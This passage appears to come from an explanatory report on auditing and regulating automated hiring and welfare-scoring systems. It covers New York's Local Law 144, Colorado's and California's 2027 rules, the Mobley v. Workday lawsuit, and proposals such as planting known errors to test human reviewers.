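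In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also found problems with the law's ratios, its coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data. They sell software for complying with the law, so they have an interest in a better-designed audit, but their criticisms match the gaps in the rules.

Few employers published audits or notices. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that a search of 391 employers found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, researchers knew of 116, still very few for a city of New York's size.

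These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's rules limit this to tools whose output is the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or one that overrides other conclusions. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters give the score less weight than that, and outsiders have no way to check. An employer that posts nothing might be breaking the law, using a tool the law doesn't cover, or using no tool at all.

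Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result, because rejected applicants could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. The published audits may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people involved in the audits and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. The law left employers, vendors and auditors to decide which tools it covered and who counted as independent.

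The city's enforcement did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who don't know that an employer uses such a tool are unlikely to complain about it.

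DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it wouldn't change what they measure or make employers act on them.

Publishing test results can still change products. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini that Galdón-Clavell cites, retested software from three companies that an earlier audit had publicly named. The software classifies people's gender from photographs. Since the earlier audit, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 35 to 17 per cent at IBM, 35 to 4 per cent at Face++ and 21 to 2 per cent at Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group.

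The comparison is the best evidence that audits can work, though it doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier. The conditions were also very different from New York's. The researchers chose the companies, ran the tests themselves and published the results without needing anyone's permission.

### Impact assessments and public registers

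In an impact assessment, an organisation describes a planned system, the people it might harm and how it will protect them. A public register lists the systems an authority uses. Both can reveal a problem before it harms anyone, but there is little evidence of how often they do.

Amsterdam's assessments did not predict the bias that appeared in the pilot, and its register still omits the result. This is only one case, and the city was unusually open about its work. A less careful authority would probably have written a less useful assessment.

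New York City publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the March 2026 edition had a record number of entries, but the Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. The city also had no formal process for the public to raise concerns. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to provide one. The law required the city to create the office by June 2026, but by August the city had announced only that the budget included six positions for it.

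Registers are useful even if agencies can leave things out, because journalists and lawyers can't ask for the test results of a system they have never heard of. An entry would be more useful if it had to include those results, good or bad.

A 2024 Colorado law would have provided a larger test of impact assessments by requiring companies to complete them every year for high-risk systems, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. According to GLACIS (2026), a company that sells compliance services, the new law has no such requirement.

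### Explanations and appeals

People who suspect a mistake need to know what happened before they can challenge it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used in an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of the assessment. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing only a formula would not. If the credit company claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

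Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further in some respects. An organisation must tell people that it uses automated technology in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important services. If the technology materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must explain the technology's role within 30 days. That person can ask for corrections to inaccurate data and for "meaningful human review".

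The law is unusually precise about what counts as such a review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision and know the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also examine the relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Robert Williams's arrest would not have met this standard, because nobody looked beyond the resemblance.

The right has large gaps, however. An organisation only has to offer the review where this is "commercially reasonable", which might exclude most rejected applicants for a job that attracts thousands. People can correct facts but not scores or predictions. If a model undervalues a woman because of biased labels, every fact in her file may be correct, so she would have nothing to correct. The law also exempts some technology used to prevent fraud, so it might not cover a score like the one in the Dutch benefits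 affair.

California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, again show the problem with "solely". According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, they apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making, so a company can avoid them by involving a person who understands the output, considers other information and has authority to change the result. Colorado's law applies even when a person decides, as long as the output has more than a minimal influence. This seems better, given how closely people's choices can follow a recommendation.

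### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday, whose software employers use to manage job applications, faces a major American lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its software and getting none. Some rejections came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. The judge rejected his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his claim of disparate impact to proceed. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others.

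The number of rejections is weaker evidence than it sounds. The plaintiffs cite 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, or about 7.6 offers per hundred applications. If Mobley had that chance each time, and the decisions were independent, the probability of 100 rejections would be less than 1 in 2,000. But many jobs are more competitive than average, and with a 2 per cent chance each time, the probability would be 13 per cent.

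In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join an age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 did. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring the race, sex, age and disability claims as class actions, which could cover millions of applicants. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge has also let claims under California law continue.

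Workday asked the court on 10 November to refuse the class actions and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and choose whether to switch on the disputed features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. Applicants reported being rejected by, or hearing nothing from, the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not. The data disclosed in the case contain no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

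These are one side's arguments, and the judge will not hear them until 9 March 2027. The comparison between employers is less damaging to the plaintiffs than it seems, because most applicants get rejected everywhere. A better test would be whether older applicants' chances fell relative to younger applicants' after an employer switched a feature on. Graduation dates might provide rough ages.

Workday's point about missing evidence is stronger, but it also shows why individual challenges are so difficult, since applicants can't prove that a model scored them if nobody told them. The case has taken almost four years to reach a dispute over who may sue together, and no court has ruled on whether the tools discriminate. But the case has forced Workday to disclose details about its customers' settings that New York's audits do not require.

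### Discrimination law at the end of 2026

Most American discrimination law applies to software without mentioning it. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC case alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had discovered this by applying twice with different dates of birth. A small bias in a learned model would be much harder to catch this way than iTutorGroup's rule, which someone had written.

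Cases about learned models usually depend on disparate impact, and the federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, and the EEOC told its staff to close the remaining ones by the end of September. The Justice Department went further in 2026 with an opinion against the employment guidelines. Private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue, but applicants now have to gather the evidence and pay for the case themselves.

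The department's worry about race-based decisions is justified if an employer adjusts results until the ratios look right. But some developers have reduced disparities by choosing better information instead. Without disparate impact claims, employers would have less reason to look for such improvements.

State laws on AI bias differ. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Under a Texas law that took effect at the same time, disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment law to automated systems and make testing for bias relevant to an employer's defence.

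Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest such provision in the country. Colorado's new law contains a very similar clause.

These rules can change quickly, as they did in Colorado. The state's 2024 act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In December 2025 the president criticised the act in an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

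The new act leaves discrimination to the state's existing law but sets rules for who is liable. A court must divide fault between a system's developer and the customer who used it, and the developer is responsible only if the customer used the system as intended. Neither can use a contract to pass liability for its own discrimination to the other. These rules address part of the dispute in Mobley's case, where the vendor blames the employers.

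Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act's new duties on notice, explanation and review. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if it can be fixed. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of a full-time post. New York's experience suggests that this arrangement will uncover few violations that companies don't disclose.

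Enforcement may also start slowly. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after xAI's lawsuit. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations." In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve more months. Consumer groups including EPIC want stronger rules.

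### Designs for better scrutiny

Researchers have suggested, and some organisations have tried, more demanding ways to check a model and the people who oversee it:

| Design | Where it has been tried | What remains largely untried |
|---|---|---|
| Testing reviewers with planted errors | Laboratory experiments, airport X-ray screening | Routine use in hiring and benefits |
| Recording overrides | American courts, Jobindex | A general duty to record and analyse them |
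| Independent access to outcome data | pymetrics and Amsterdam, voluntarily | A legal right of access to hiring data |
| Power to suspend a system | Amsterdam's pilot, a Dutch court | Stopping rules fixed in advance |

Airports test their security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. An employer or agency could similarly mix cases with known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work. This would largely solve the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. A reviewer who normally catches half of all errors would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing ten in a row. Measuring one reviewer's detection rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 planted errors, so an agency might measure the rate for a whole team instead.

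The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. An agency that planted only misspelt numbers, which people in the emissions experiment caught easily, would greatly overestimate how well its staff catch real errors. The agency would also need to include correct results, to see how often reviewers rejected them, and to remove every planted case before it affected a real person.

Records of overrides show what reviewers do with real cases. They made the study by Angelova and colleagues possible, while the lack of comparable records limited the Barcelona audit. Colorado will require organisations to keep records for three years, but its law doesn't specifically mention overrides.

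A useful record would include the score, the reviewer's decision and reason, the time she took and what happened afterwards. Asking for reasons only when she disagrees with the score could discourage her from disagreeing, as extra typing did in the emissions experiment. An organisation could avoid this by requiring reasons for a random sample of all decisions. For part of that sample, it could hide the score until she had made up her own mind, which would show how much the score changes her decisions.

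Neither method reveals errors that the model and the reviewer share, such as those from a biased label. To find these, someone outside the organisation needs data on outcomes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect. An auditor paid by the employer may not be able to demand much access or evidence. A law could instead require vendors to keep applications, scores and later results for approved researchers. Where privacy is a concern, the law could follow Amsterdam's arrangement with journalists, although the researchers would need some way to verify the results.

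Findings have little effect unless someone can act on them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to identify possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not protect privacy adequately. The AI Act will require organisations that deploy a high-risk system to suspend it when they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but these will often be the same organisations that chose the system and defended it.

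If a city agreed beforehand on a rule for ending a pilot, stopping would depend less on an official's willingness to admit a mistake. The rule could be, for example, to stop if one group's rate of wrongful flags was clearly more than 20 per cent above another's after a fixed number of cases. That number would need to be large enough to keep chance differences from triggering the rule. Amsterdam had no published rule of this kind, so the decision to stop depended on one official.
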